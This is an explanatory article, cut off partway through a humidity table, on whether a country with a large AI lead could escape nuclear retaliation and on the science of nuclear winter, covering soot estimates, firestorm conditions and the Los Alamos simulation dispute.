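# Nuclear winter, global famine and resilient food: could a country with a large AI lead survive a rival's nuclear retaliation?

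## What is nuclear winter, and why does it matter to a country with an AI lead?

Nuclear winter is a severe global cooling and darkening that could follow a large nuclear war. Nuclear explosions over cities and industrial sites would start enormous fires, producing soot, the dark particles from incomplete burning that absorb sunlight. If enough soot rose into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, it would spread around the globe, stay up for years and leave the ground too cold, dark and dry for normal harvests. People could then starve in countries that no warhead had hit. A smaller war would produce less soot and a milder drop in temperature, usually called cooling rather than winter.

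Nobody knows how many people would die this way. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped found the field, gave rough estimates in the abstract of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental change and social breakdown together could kill ten times as many. He added that the environmental deaths are much harder to predict than those from the explosions.

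Some writers expect that a state with a large lead over its rivals in AI (an AI leader) could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all of them. The usual objection is that some of those rivals have nuclear weapons.

### Why retaliation limits what an AI leader can demand

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from doing something by convincing it that the action would be too harmful to itself or too unlikely to work. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on the second strike, which is a state's nuclear retaliation after it has been attacked. Some of its weapons must survive the attack, so the United States spreads its warheads across hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can move around, while Britain relies on submarines alone. When two rivals both have forces that can survive,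 each expects to be destroyed if it attacks. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, and *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) says it has restrained great-power war since the late 1950s.

Strategists also sort nuclear strikes by target. A counterforce strike attacks the enemy's nuclear forces, and a countervalue strike attacks its cities and industry. A state that wanted to disarm its rival would choose counterforce, but one with only a few warheads left would probably choose countervalue, since a few warheads do the most harm over cities.

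Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, applied this logic to AI in an article for *Foreign Affairs* and then in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in November 2025. They claim that the threat of retaliation limits coercion. Winter-Levy argued that once both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which will run the greater risk of escalation. Governments will run very large risks over their territory or their own survival, so a rival cannot safely coerce them over either, however rich it is. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet Washington has little power to make Russia or North Korea give way on what they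 care about most.

A country with an AI lead could still do a lot without provoking nuclear retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake to risk a nuclear exchange. They think an AI leader might start and win proxy wars with impunity. In their view, a nuclear state that lost the AI race would lose influence abroad but could still defend its own territory.

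A country with an AI lead could remove this limit only by stopping its rival's retaliatory strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani identify three ways to try: destroy the arsenal before it launches, disable the command system that would order the launch, or intercept the missiles in flight.

Destroying the arsenal means finding every silo, truck and submarine and hitting them all at about the same moment. AI could help a good deal. Software that combines sonar, magnetic readings and satellite radar might pick out submarines, and image recognition could shrink the area an attacker has to search and then bombard to destroy missile trucks. But seawater blocks radar, the search for submarines covers tens of millions of square miles, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure. The defender's countermeasures can also be very cheap. Lalwani's examples include dummy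 trucks and netting over roads.

The most plausible attack on nuclear command is a cyberattack, which might delay a launch order long enough for the attacker to destroy the remaining missile trucks and submarines. But American nuclear command runs on more than 150 systems, and some states' bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Even cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically.

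A missile defense system has under 30 minutes to intercept missiles that travel at 20 times the speed of sound and release decoys that cost less than the interceptors wasted on them. Winter-Levy mentioned that Americans have discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's. A rival could also avoid missile defenses by using a nuclear torpedo or smuggling in a bomb.

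A first strike that is 95% effective still leaves 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, which can do vast damage, according to 80,000 Hours' written summary of its interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). That is about 78 of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads the New START treaty allowed Russia, or about 30 of China's roughly 600 warheads. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* concludes, by different reasoning, that dozens of warheads could survive even an attack planned by an early superintelligence.

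Whether 30 warheads would deter a leader depends partly on the leader. Most academics who study deterrence think the difference between a large and a small retaliation hardly matters, because either would be a catastrophe. American policy has long followed the opposing view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy called the choice between the two views political rather than technological.

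A more basic objection is that deterrence may only buy time, as *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues. Its best point is that a first strike and a missile shield can each be imperfect if they are used together, because the shield only needs to stop the warheads the strike missed. If a strike destroyed 95% of 1,550 warheads and interceptors stopped 90% of the rest, about eight would arrive. The post still concludes that the United States probably could not do this to China, which has its own AI industry to respond with. Russia looks more vulnerable, and the smaller nuclear states even more so.

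Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that dangerous windows of vulnerability would open if AI progress outran other states' ability to adapt. This is a weakness in their argument, because so much of it depends on countermeasures, which take time. Their point about testing is stronger. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, so a president would have to risk the country on a system that had never carried one out.

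### The harvest problem

Even if an AI leader destroyed or paralysed most of a rival's arsenal and shot down the rest, soot from fires abroad could still make its harvests fail. The leader's own attack could start those fires. Winter-Levy noted that a disarming strike would itself use hundreds of nuclear weapons, possibly thousands, and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that an attacker could ruin itself in this way.

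If this is right, a country with an AI lead would need more than a successful strike and good defenses against retaliation to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It would also have to feed its people for years without normal farming, or find a way to win that burned very little.

A cornered rival might try to exploit nuclear winter. Goldstein and Salib imagine a weaker state that threatens to set off a hidden stockpile of warheads in a remote part of its own territory. Missile defence would be useless against this threat because no missile would be launched. The remote location is a flaw, though, because most of the smoke comes from what the explosions set alight, and remote places usually have no cities to burn. A government prepared to burn its own cities could make a much more serious threat.

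### From warheads to famine

All of this depends on a long chain of causes. In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress ordered, an expert committee traced the chain link by link. Simplified, it runs like this:

1. Warheads explode. The heat can ignite material kilometres away, and the blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires, though it can also blow flames out.
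2. The fires spread. Where there is enough to burn and the weather allows, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a fire over a wide area whose rising hot air draws in strong winds from all sides. Elsewhere the wind pushes the fire along as a moving front.
3. The fires give off smoke, and part of the smoke is soot. Researchers measure it in teragrams (Tg). One teragram is a million tonnes.
4. Hot air carries the smoke upward. Rain removes some of it, and some may reach the stratosphere.
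5. Soot in the stratosphere blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly and the oceans slowly, and rainfall drops. The ozone layer also thins, which lets more ultraviolet light through once the smoke begins to clear.
6. Crops yield less, or fail.
7. People go hungry. How many starve depends on food stocks, trade and what governments do.

Every link in the chain adds uncertainty, and the committee stressed that the total can only grow from one link to the next. Several early links are multiplied together to estimate the soot: the area burned, the fuel on each square metre, the share of that fuel which burns, and the soot from each kilogram burned. If each of those four numbers were double its true value, the soot estimate would be 16 times its true value. Human behaviour is the main unknown at both ends of the chain, since nobody can model with much confidence how leaders would choose targets or whether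 countries would keep exporting grain. The committee ran no simulations of its own and did not say how likely a nuclear winter is.

### Why soot in the stratosphere lasts for years

Height matters so much because the lowest two layers of the atmosphere behave very differently. In the troposphere, the layer we live in, air generally gets colder with height. Warm air near the ground is lighter than the air above it, so it rises and forms clouds and rain. Smoke in this layer settles out or washes out within days or weeks. Removal by cloud and rain is called rainout.

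The stratosphere starts roughly 10 to 17 km up, where the air gets warmer with height instead of cooler. Air that drifts upward there is colder and heavier than the air around it, so it sinks back. Very little air moves up or down, and there is almost no rain to wash particles out. They leave mainly through a slow worldwide circulation that takes about three years to turn over.

Soot can also keep rising after the fire's heat stops lifting it. It absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. Through this self-lofting, smoke that a fire leaves in the upper troposphere may still reach the stratosphere if rain doesn't remove it first. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory disagreed with the main nuclear winter group about how much soot would get there.

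### How the theory developed

Before the 1980s, scientists had considered whether a nuclear war could change the climate and mostly dismissed the concern. In *Wintry Doom* (American Institute of Physics, 2022), the historian Spencer Weart describes a National Academy of Sciences panel that thought mainly about dust and concluded in 1975 that a nuclear war would affect the climate about as much as a large volcanic eruption.

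Paul Crutzen and John Birks changed that in 1982. A journal of the Swedish Academy of Sciences had asked for a paper on nuclear war and the atmosphere, and they began with ozone, their specialty. They found less damage than earlier studies had predicted, because arsenals had moved to smaller warheads that would send less nitrogen oxide high into the stratosphere. They then turned to smoke, which Crutzen had recently been sampling from burning forest in Brazil. They estimated that two months of wildfires would put 200 to 400 Tg of particles over half of the Northern Hemisphere and cut summer noon sunlight at the ground by a factor of 2 to 150. They did not work out whether the surface would cool. Birks described this history in *Supersonic airliners, ozone, and wildfire smoke* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, May 2026).

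A year later, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan predicted the cooling in a paper known as TTAPS, after their initials. Turco coined the name "nuclear winter". They included smoke from burning cities, which produce more of it than forests do. In their main case, a war with a total yield of 5,000 megatons (equal to 5,000 million tonnes of TNT) produced about 225 Tg of smoke, 30% of it soot, and temperatures in continental interiors fell to around −23 °C. Turco and colleagues (1983) found that even a 100-megaton war could have severe effects if it hit cities.

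The model behind these numbers was crude. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds or ocean, and used an assumed 30% reduction in cooling to account for the sea's warmth. It also placed only about 5% of the smoke in the stratosphere. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a three-dimensional model the same year and also got a winter over land, but their model had only two vertical layers.

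More detailed studies lowered the estimates of cooling. A National Research Council study in 1985 put it at 10 to 20 °C, and in 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that "nuclear autumn" would be a better name. Autumn temperatures during the growing season would still ruin harvests.

By then the idea was political. Weart notes that the TTAPS group published with the open aim of promoting arms control, and that most of their critics opposed disarmament. In *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) credit the theory with helping to end the arms race, and quote both Reagan and Gorbachev taking it seriously. Several of them did some of the nuclear winter research themselves. Weart, who did not, thinks the warnings probably influenced some policymakers but not others.

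Climate modelling of nuclear war then stopped for about 15 years. It resumed in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed 100 bombs of Hiroshima size on cities, less than 1% of the world's arsenal by yield or number, and estimated 5 Tg of soot. In a modern climate model, that much soot cooled the planet by about 1.25 °C on average and cut rainfall by a tenth. The team also simulated 150 Tg, which they thought American and Russian arsenals could still produce. This caused a nuclear winter, with summer temperatures below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

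The new result was how long the cooling would last. The 1980s models could simulate only weeks or months, and their atmospheres stopped too low to follow the smoke as it rose. The 2007 model reached 80 km and ran for a decade. In the 5 Tg case, soot took about seven years to fall to 37% of its starting amount. Any country would find it much harder to store enough food for a bad decade than for one bad summer.

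The scenarios have also changed. The National Academies committee noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than anyone now has. It proposed four cases for future work: 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The UN's first scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027.

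## How much soot would burning cities produce?

To estimate the soot from a nuclear war, researchers multiply six numbers:

soot = detonations that start mass fires × area burned by each × fuel load × fraction of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × fraction of the soot that escapes rainout

Fuel load is the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area, often measured in grams per square centimetre (g/cm²). One g/cm² equals 10 kg per square metre. A mass fire can be a firestorm or a conflagration (a large fire that advances with the wind).

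A 15-kiloton weapon, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would burn 1.3 Tg of fuel if it set fire to 13 km² of city with a fuel load of 10 g/cm² and all the fuel burned. If 2% of that fuel turned into soot and rain removed a fifth of the soot, about 0.02 Tg would be left. Under the same assumptions, a 100-kiloton weapon would burn about 87 km² and leave about 0.14 Tg of soot if burned area grows in proportion to yield.

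### Where 5 Tg and 180 Tg come from

Nobody has mapped the burnable material in hundreds of cities, so Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, estimated it from population. Earlier work had estimated that the developed world held about 11 tonnes of wood, stored oil, plastics and asphalt roofing per person around 1980. A separate survey of American buildings implied between 9 and 17 tonnes per person. Toon's group multiplied 11 tonnes by the number of people living in each burned circle, then assumed that all of the material burned and that 1.6% of its mass remained in the air as soot after rain removed some.

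By this method, fifty 15-kiloton weapons would produce about 1.2 Tg of soot from American cities, 2.9 Tg from Pakistani ones, 3.7 Tg from Indian ones and 5.2 Tg from Chinese ones. The differences come entirely from population density. A war in which India and Pakistan each fired 50 of these weapons would produce 6.6 Tg, but the group's climate simulations used 5 Tg.

The method assigns an Indian city dweller as much burnable property as an American. The group doubted this, and compared car ownership, household waste and consumption of wood and paper. They concluded that people in developing countries might have only a third to a half as much burnable property as people in rich countries, but they did not apply this correction to their soot totals. It would reduce the 6.6 Tg estimate to 2 or 3 Tg.

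*Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, Physics Today, 2008) applied the method to a much larger war. It assumed that Russia and the United States each exploded 2,200 warheads, the upper limit on deployed warheads under a 2002 arms treaty. Russia fired 1,000 at the United States and 200 each at France, Germany, Britain, Japan, India and Pakistan. The United States fired 1,100 each at Russia and China. Each warhead had a yield of 100 kilotons, and the explosions were far enough apart that no two fires competed for the same fuel. The estimated total was 180 Tg of soot, somewhat more than the 150 Tg in the group's climate simulations.

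The average is 0.04 Tg per warhead, well below the 0.14 Tg in the worked example, because there are few very dense places to target. In an attack on China with 2,000 warheads, the first 510 would produce half of the soot. One American submarine carrying 144 warheads could produce about 23 Tg from Chinese cities, or almost 10 Tg from Russian ones. So if attackers target the densest cities first, halving an arsenal cuts the possible soot by much less than half.

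### How many warheads would hit cities?

The world had about 65,000 nuclear warheads in 1985 and about 12,500 in 2023. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each until it ended in February 2026, and both countries have more in storage. According to estimates from 2023 and 2024, China had 500 warheads (about 600 in newer estimates), France 290, Britain 225, Pakistan 170, India 160 and North Korea 50.

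A country would probably not fire everything it has. Some warheads are in reserve, some missiles and bombers are under repair, and an enemy strike would destroy others. Leaders may also escalate in steps and stop partway. For these reasons the National Academies assumed that each side would use about half of its weapons. The committee also expected most of them to hit military targets outside cities:

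| War | Warheads | In or next to cities | Yields of the city warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 280 of 100 kilotons, 120 of 500 |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | 40 of 100 kilotons, 120 of 500, 20 of 1,000 |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 20 of 20 kilotons |
| One warhead fired as a warning | 1 | 0 | none |

The large war has 400 city detonations, compared with 4,400 in the Toon papers, and the regional war has 20, compared with 100. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said that only the larger scenarios would probably have global effects, and that for smaller wars it would depend on the context.

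The committee gave no probabilities, and warned that the real number of warheads could be more than double or less than half its figures. The share aimed at cities seems even harder to predict. The committee assumed leaders would mainly want to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons, but a government with only a few warheads left would probably aim them at cities.

Overlap between targets also reduces the soot, because the same area can't burn twice. In the late 1980s Brian Bush, Richard Small and colleagues studied a hypothetical Soviet attack on 3,030 specific targets in the United States, such as bases, refineries and harbours. Many were so close together that the attack burned only 348 separate areas, or one for every 8.7 warheads. Toon and Turco converted the result to their own terms and got about 21 Tg of soot. Their own scenario for an attack on the United States produced 28 Tg with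 a third as many warheads and a fifteenth of the explosive power, because they spaced the warheads out.

### Would every detonation start a mass fire?

Many climate studies assume so, and the National Academies committee thought it unlikely. The evidence comes mostly from the Second World War.

Allied bombers set off a firestorm in Hamburg in 1943. The district that burned held perhaps 15 to 20 g/cm² of fuel, though published estimates run from 12 to 47. The fires covered about 10 km². They were widespread within half an hour, peaked after two or three hours and lasted five or six hours. The firestorm in Dresden covered twice that area. In Tokyo, the wind drove the flames across the city, causing a conflagration rather than a firestorm.

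At Hiroshima, the bomb's heat lit thin materials such as paper and fabric, and the blast broke gas lines and electrical equipment. Investigators estimated that blast damage of this kind started more than half of the fires. The fires spread widely within about 30 minutes, and violent winds blew from 11 in the morning until 3 in the afternoon. About 11 to 13 km² burned.

The fire at Nagasaki covered only a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima. It completely destroyed 23% of the city's buildings, compared with 63% of Hiroshima's. The usual explanations are that hills shielded parts of Nagasaki from the heat, buildings were farther apart where the bomb fell, and the weather was different. Researchers still don't know how much the blast helped or hindered either fire.

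In 1965 R. M. Rodden and colleagues used cases like these to set out conditions for a firestorm: at least 3.9 g/cm² of fuel, half of the buildings on fire at the same time, wind below 3.6 metres per second, and a burning area of more than 1.3 km². The fuel threshold is their estimate for Hiroshima, the lowest among the firestorms they studied, so less fuel might also be enough. The committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions.

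Whether a modern city meets the fuel condition depends on where the bomb falls. American cities average 1.4 to 2.1 g/cm² of fuel across buildings and open ground, and industry is the only main type of land use that exceeds the threshold, at 4.4. But a 1982 analysis of three model American cities put the innermost 2 km at 23 to 63 g/cm², and the ring from 2 to 6 km out at 7 to 18. A small weapon aimed at the centre could easily ignite enough fuel for a firestorm, while much of the area hit by a large one would be suburbs with less fuel.

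Firefighters would probably make little difference near the explosion. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the bombs destroyed most of the equipment, killed many of the crews and broke the water mains. Further out, modern fire-resistant buildings and surviving fire services might slow the spread, but nobody knows by how much. A city without a firestorm could still produce a lot of soot. Conflagrations form under a wider range of conditions than firestorms and can burn large areas, although they may leave more fuel unburned and send their smoke to lower altitudes.

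### How much area would each weapon burn?

Toon and Turco scaled burned area in proportion to yield. This would be right in perfectly clear air, because the heat reaching a given area falls with the square of distance. But real air absorbs and scatters some of the heat. A bigger bomb also gives off its heat more slowly, so the same material needs a larger dose to catch fire.

Researchers commonly assume that 12 calories per square centimetre will ignite a modern city. By the committee's figures, a 20-kiloton airburst delivers that much heat to 13 km², a 100-kiloton one to 53 km² and a 500-kiloton one to 194 km². Scaling up from Hiroshima in proportion to yield gives 87 km² and 433 km² for the two larger weapons, which are too high by factors of 1.6 and 2.2.

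The true area could be smaller still, because buildings shield some of the ground from the flash. A three-dimensional simulation of a 10-kiloton explosion in San Francisco found that the area receiving enough heat to start fires was much smaller than the flat-ground formula predicts. But fires at Hiroshima started at only about 5 calories per square centimetre, and fires can spread well past the area that the flash ignites.

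### How much fuel is there, and how much of it burns?

Fuel load is probably the least certain physical factor. A study of Washington, D.C., found between 3 and 38 tonnes of burnable material per person, depending on the type of district, so a single figure of 11 tonnes can be badly wrong for any one target.

The figures for India look especially high. Toon's group estimated an average of 35 g/cm² of combustible material over its 50 Indian targets. A survey of homes in Kanpur in 1991 and 1992 found about 3 g per cm² of floor. At that density, buildings almost 12 storeys high would have to cover the whole target area, including the streets, to reach 35 g/cm². Warehouses, vehicles and fuel depots hold more combustible material than homes do, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

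Concrete cities still contain plenty to burn. In a modern office building the fuel is mainly furniture, paper and fittings, and Toon's group cites estimates of 1.4 to 1.9 g/cm² per floor for the World Trade Center. At the upper figure, a 20-storey block would hold 38 g/cm² over its footprint. Concrete construction affects how much of this fuel burns. When a concrete building collapses, the rubble can bury its contents and cut them off from the air. One standard reference on nuclear weapons estimates that this reduces early fires by up to 30 or 40% in some cases. But the blast can also increase burning by cracking open fire-resistant walls, and nobody understands well how buried material burns in the hours that follow.

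Toon's group assumed in 2007 that all the fuel would burn, and called this an upper limit. Other studies of urban fires have used 50% or 75%, and one value in the committee's list is 19%. In a 2019 study, Toon and colleagues kept 100% for firestorms but used 50% for conflagrations.

### How sooty is the smoke?

The Toon papers assume about 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel before rainout. Measurements from burning buildings suggest about 8 grams, and forest fires produce only 0.5 grams.

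Much of the difference comes from oil, plastics and asphalt. Toon's group assumed that wood gives off 1% of its mass as soot, close to the measured value for whole buildings, while petroleum products give off 6%, plastics 8% and asphalt roofing 10%. These three make up only about a sixth of the fuel in the group's estimate but produce about 60% of the soot. The high values are plausible for oil at least, since measurements of burning crude after the Deepwater Horizon spill gave 3.9% and 5.3%. Plastic use per person in the United States doubled between 1980 and 1995, but doubling the plastics in the estimate raised the overall soot yield after rainout only from 1.6% to 1.8%.

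The building measurements are limited because they come mostly from experimental fires in enclosed spaces, and a burning city would have different temperatures and air supply. Eight grams is still the better-supported number for ordinary buildings, though a target full of fuel tanks could give off much more.

The group assumed that rain above the fire removes 20% of the soot, and said the share could be higher. They based the 20% figure on forest fires, where smoke seems to contain so many particles that cloud droplets stay too small to fall as rain. The National Academies committee lists removal by rain among the major unknowns.

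### Multiplying the corrections

The table shows what happens to the worked example for one 100-kiloton weapon when one input changes at a time.

| Change | Soot from one 100-kiloton weapon |
|---|---|
| None (87 km², 10 g/cm², all burned, 2% soot, 20% rainout) | 0.14 Tg |
| Fuel load of 35 g/cm², as in Toon's Indian targets | 0.49 Tg |
| Burned area of 53 km² | 0.08 Tg |
| Half of the fuel burns | 0.07 Tg |
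| Soot yield of 0.77%, as for burning buildings | 0.05 Tg |
| Fuel load of 1.75 g/cm², an average American city | 0.02 Tg |
| All four lower values together | 0.003 Tg |

None of the four lower values is extreme, but together they cut the soot by a factor of almost 50.

Sceptics have done a similar calculation for the 180 Tg war. They correct for smaller arsenals, targets chosen for military reasons rather than flammability, modern buildings that resist fire better than Japanese houses did in 1945, burned area that grows more slowly than yield, and smoke that never reaches the stratosphere. Together, these corrections would reduce the estimate by a factor of between 48 and 468, to between 0.4 and 4 Tg.

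Defenders of the higher estimates reply that the corrections overlap. If a war has fewer warheads, or each burns a smaller circle, the places spared are mostly thinly built, so soot falls proportionally less than the number of warheads or the burned area. They add that American suburbs are still largely timber, and that people now have far more building space each than in the 1940s. They also dispute the sceptics' correction for burned area, a factor of two to three, because it is based on how blast damage grows with yield, while heat starts many of the fires. The committee's figures give a factor of 1.6 for the 100-kiloton warheads in Toon and Turco's war, which falls between the two sides. Analysts who accept some but not all of the corrections tend to estimate that a full-scale war between Russia and NATO would put 20 to 50 Tg of soot in the stratosphere.

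The lack of recorded cooling after the city fires of the Second World War is weak evidence for either side. Toon's group calculated that Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki together could have emitted only about 5% as much smoke as the 100-weapon war they modeled, too little for the instruments of the time to detect.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the burned areas in the committee's scenarios. If those areas hold 10 g/cm² of fuel, all of it burns and the soot yield is 2%, the 400 city warheads in the war between the United States and Russia would produce about 60 Tg after rainout. With the lower fuel load, half of it burned and the lower soot yield, they would produce about 2 Tg. The war between the United States and China would produce nearly as much, roughly 50 Tg and just under 2 Tg under the same two sets of assumptions, because its city warheads are larger on average.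 The regional war would produce at most 0.4 Tg, or a little over 1 Tg with Toon's fuel loads for India and Pakistan.

The upper figures are probably too high for these wars. They assume that no fires overlap and that every city warhead explodes in the air, but in the war with China 150 of the 180 city warheads explode at or near the ground, where they spread less heat. A 500-kiloton weapon would also burn large suburban areas with less than 10 g/cm² of fuel. However, the calculation leaves out fires outside cities, and leaders who wanted to burn cities could aim many more than 400 warheads at them. On present evidence, producing 180 Tg of soot seems to require both larger deployed arsenals and deliberate attacks on cities, but tens of teragrams remain possible.

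The lower figure of 2 Tg is about as much soot as the world's wildfires emit in an ordinary year (estimates run from 1.9 to 3.9 Tg), and most wildfire soot never rises high enough to cool the planet. The biggest reason for the gap between 2 and 60 Tg is the fuel load, or how much there is to burn in cities, which researchers could measure in peacetime. The committee recommended that the US government fund better maps and models of it.

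## Would the soot reach the stratosphere?

The totals in the last section assume that rain removes a fifth of the soot and that the rest gets high enough to stay up for years. In simulations at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere. In the National Academies' scenario for a war between the United States and Russia, the fires could give off as much as 75 Tg of soot. Of that, 60 Tg would stay up if rain removed only a fifth, but less than 5 Tg would if the Los Alamos figure is right.

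### How a smoke plume rises

The hot air above a fire rises and carries smoke with it. As the air rises, it expands and cools by about 10 °C per kilometre. The surrounding air also gets colder with height, but usually by only about 6 °C per kilometre. A plume of dry air therefore loses about 4 °C of its extra warmth with each kilometre, and it stops rising when it is no warmer than the air around it.

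Over the tropics the stratosphere starts at about 15 km. To climb there from a height of 1 km, a dry plume has to start 14 × 4 = 56 °C warmer than the air around it, even if it never mixes with that air. Real plumes do mix. They pull in cool air through their sides, which meteorologists call entrainment, and a narrow plume dilutes faster than a wide one. A simple formula allows for this:

extra warmth needed (°C) = 4 × L × (e^(H/L) − 1)

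Here H is the climb in kilometres, L is the distance over which mixing dilutes the plume (about five times the fire's radius), and e is about 2.718. The plume needs about 65 °C of extra warmth if the fire's radius is 10 km, about 120 °C if it is 2 km (about the size of the Hiroshima fire), and about 300 °C if it is 1 km.

Moisture makes the climb much easier. As a plume cools, its water vapour condenses into cloud droplets, which freeze higher up. Both changes release latent heat, which keeps the plume warmer than the surrounding air for longer. Ordinary thunderclouds reach the bottom of the stratosphere this way, although they start at most a few degrees warmer than the air around them. A large fire can create its own thundercloud, called a pyrocumulonimbus, but this cloud can also produce rain, which brings soot back down.

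A plume that reaches the stratosphere soon loses the last of its extra warmth and spreads out sideways. The base of the stratosphere is lower towards the poles, so the same fire might put smoke into the stratosphere over Moscow but not over Mumbai. Self-lofting happens last, over days and weeks.

### The Los Alamos simulations

Many climate studies of nuclear war have placed the soot just below the stratosphere and calculated what would happen next, without simulating the fires. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) tried to simulate the whole sequence, from the fireball, spreading fire and rising smoke to the effect on the global climate. They used the same 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan that Toon and Robock had modelled in 2007.

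The team based its simulated city on the layout of a district around a country club in Atlanta. The district held about 0.91 g/cm² of burnable material, which is less than in the average American city and about a fortieth of what Toon's group had estimated for Indian targets. The air in the simulation was completely dry. The team simulated 40 minutes of fire and scaled the result up to 100 weapons.

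The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, and the vast majority of it stayed below 12 km, where weather could remove it. In a second simulation, where the blast had reduced buildings to rubble, the fires produced about 3.2 Tg, of which 0.2 Tg (6%) reached the stratosphere. These simulations covered only the first 40 minutes, and self-lofting could carry more soot up later. No climate model run using the simulated smoke produced a nuclear winter.

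As a check, they put 5 Tg of soot directly into the climate model at a height of 9 to 13 km, and the cooling was similar to what earlier studies had found. So the two groups roughly agree about the effects of soot at that height, and their dispute is about how much of it gets there.

The 3.7 Tg is close to the 5 Tg in the earlier studies only because Los Alamos counted all the fuel consumed as soot, which the team called an upper bound. At the 2% that Toon's group assumed, the same fires would have produced less than 0.1 Tg. The team therefore used a very high figure for soot per kilogram of fuel and a very low one for the fuel itself. These choices partly cancel out in the soot total, but not in the height of the smoke, because less fuel also means less heat to lift it.

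### The objections and the reply

In a 2019 comment on the study, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen of the National Center for Atmospheric Research objected that Los Alamos had simulated a suburb instead of a city, set the wind speed too high, left moisture out of the air and stopped the fire after 40 minutes. They also said the simulated fire was the wrong type because it never became a firestorm.

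In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and colleagues (2019) agreed that no firestorm had formed, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities anyway, because most of the buildings there are concrete. Their surface wind was 2.4 metres per second, below the 3.6 at which fires are thought to start moving with the wind instead of forming firestorms. They defended the short simulation by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere is produced early, by fine material that burns fast. They conceded that the question of moisture needed more research.

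They responded to the fuel objection with more simulations. One used a fuel load of about 4 g/cm², roughly the minimum for a firestorm. Another used 72.62 g/cm², which is 80 times the original figure and twice the average that Toon's group had estimated for India. A firestorm did form in that run. Scaled to 100 weapons, it produced about 24 Tg of soot, of which 1.5 Tg, again about 6%, reached the stratosphere.

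Using 80 times as much fuel left the share almost unchanged, which looks like a strong reply, but the air was still dry and the fire still lasted only 40 minutes. A hundred circles of 13 km² with that much fuel would hold about 940 Tg of fuel in total. If the team again counted all the fuel consumed as soot, less than 3% of the fuel had burned when the simulation ended. The fire in Hamburg took two or three hours to reach its peak, so a 40-minute simulation of it would have missed the most intense burning.

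### Does the air have to be damp?

In 2022, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied the role of moisture. They simulated dry plumes above fires of up to 10 km in radius and measured how much warmer each plume was than the surrounding air at a height of 1 km. With a typical firestorm's heat, the warmest plume was about 25 °C warmer. For the most favourable case, a fire with a radius of 10 km and twice as much heat, they estimated a difference of about 32 °C, which is half of what a dry plume needs to reach the tropical stratosphere.

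Adding fuel or area lifts smoke less than one might expect. Doubling the heat from each square metre raises the plume's extra warmth by only about 60%. A wider fire draws in stronger winds along the ground, which dilute the hot air before it has risen far. This probably explains why the Los Alamos share barely changed with 80 times the fuel. In dry air, even a very hot fire cannot lift much smoke to the stratosphere.

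The Berkeley researchers then repeated the Los Alamos case as closely as they could, using the same temperatures at each height and the same fuel load of 0.91 g/cm². They estimated the heat of the fire from published figures because Los Alamos had neither reported nor archived the exact values. In dry air, the smoke settled at about 5 km. At 70% relative humidity, it rose to 12 km, the base of the stratosphere in this simulation. The smoke reached the stratosphere at any humidity above 50%, while at 20% or less it behaved much as it did in dry air.

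A group led from the University of Colorado had reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by varying the weather above a large fire. It used a fuel load of 1.3 g/cm² and an area that caught fire all at once. For a fire with a radius of 2 km in light wind, the results were:

| Relative humidity | Smoke above 9 km | Smoke above 12 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 11.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 22.9% | 2.2% |
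| 75% | 44.9% | 13.6% |

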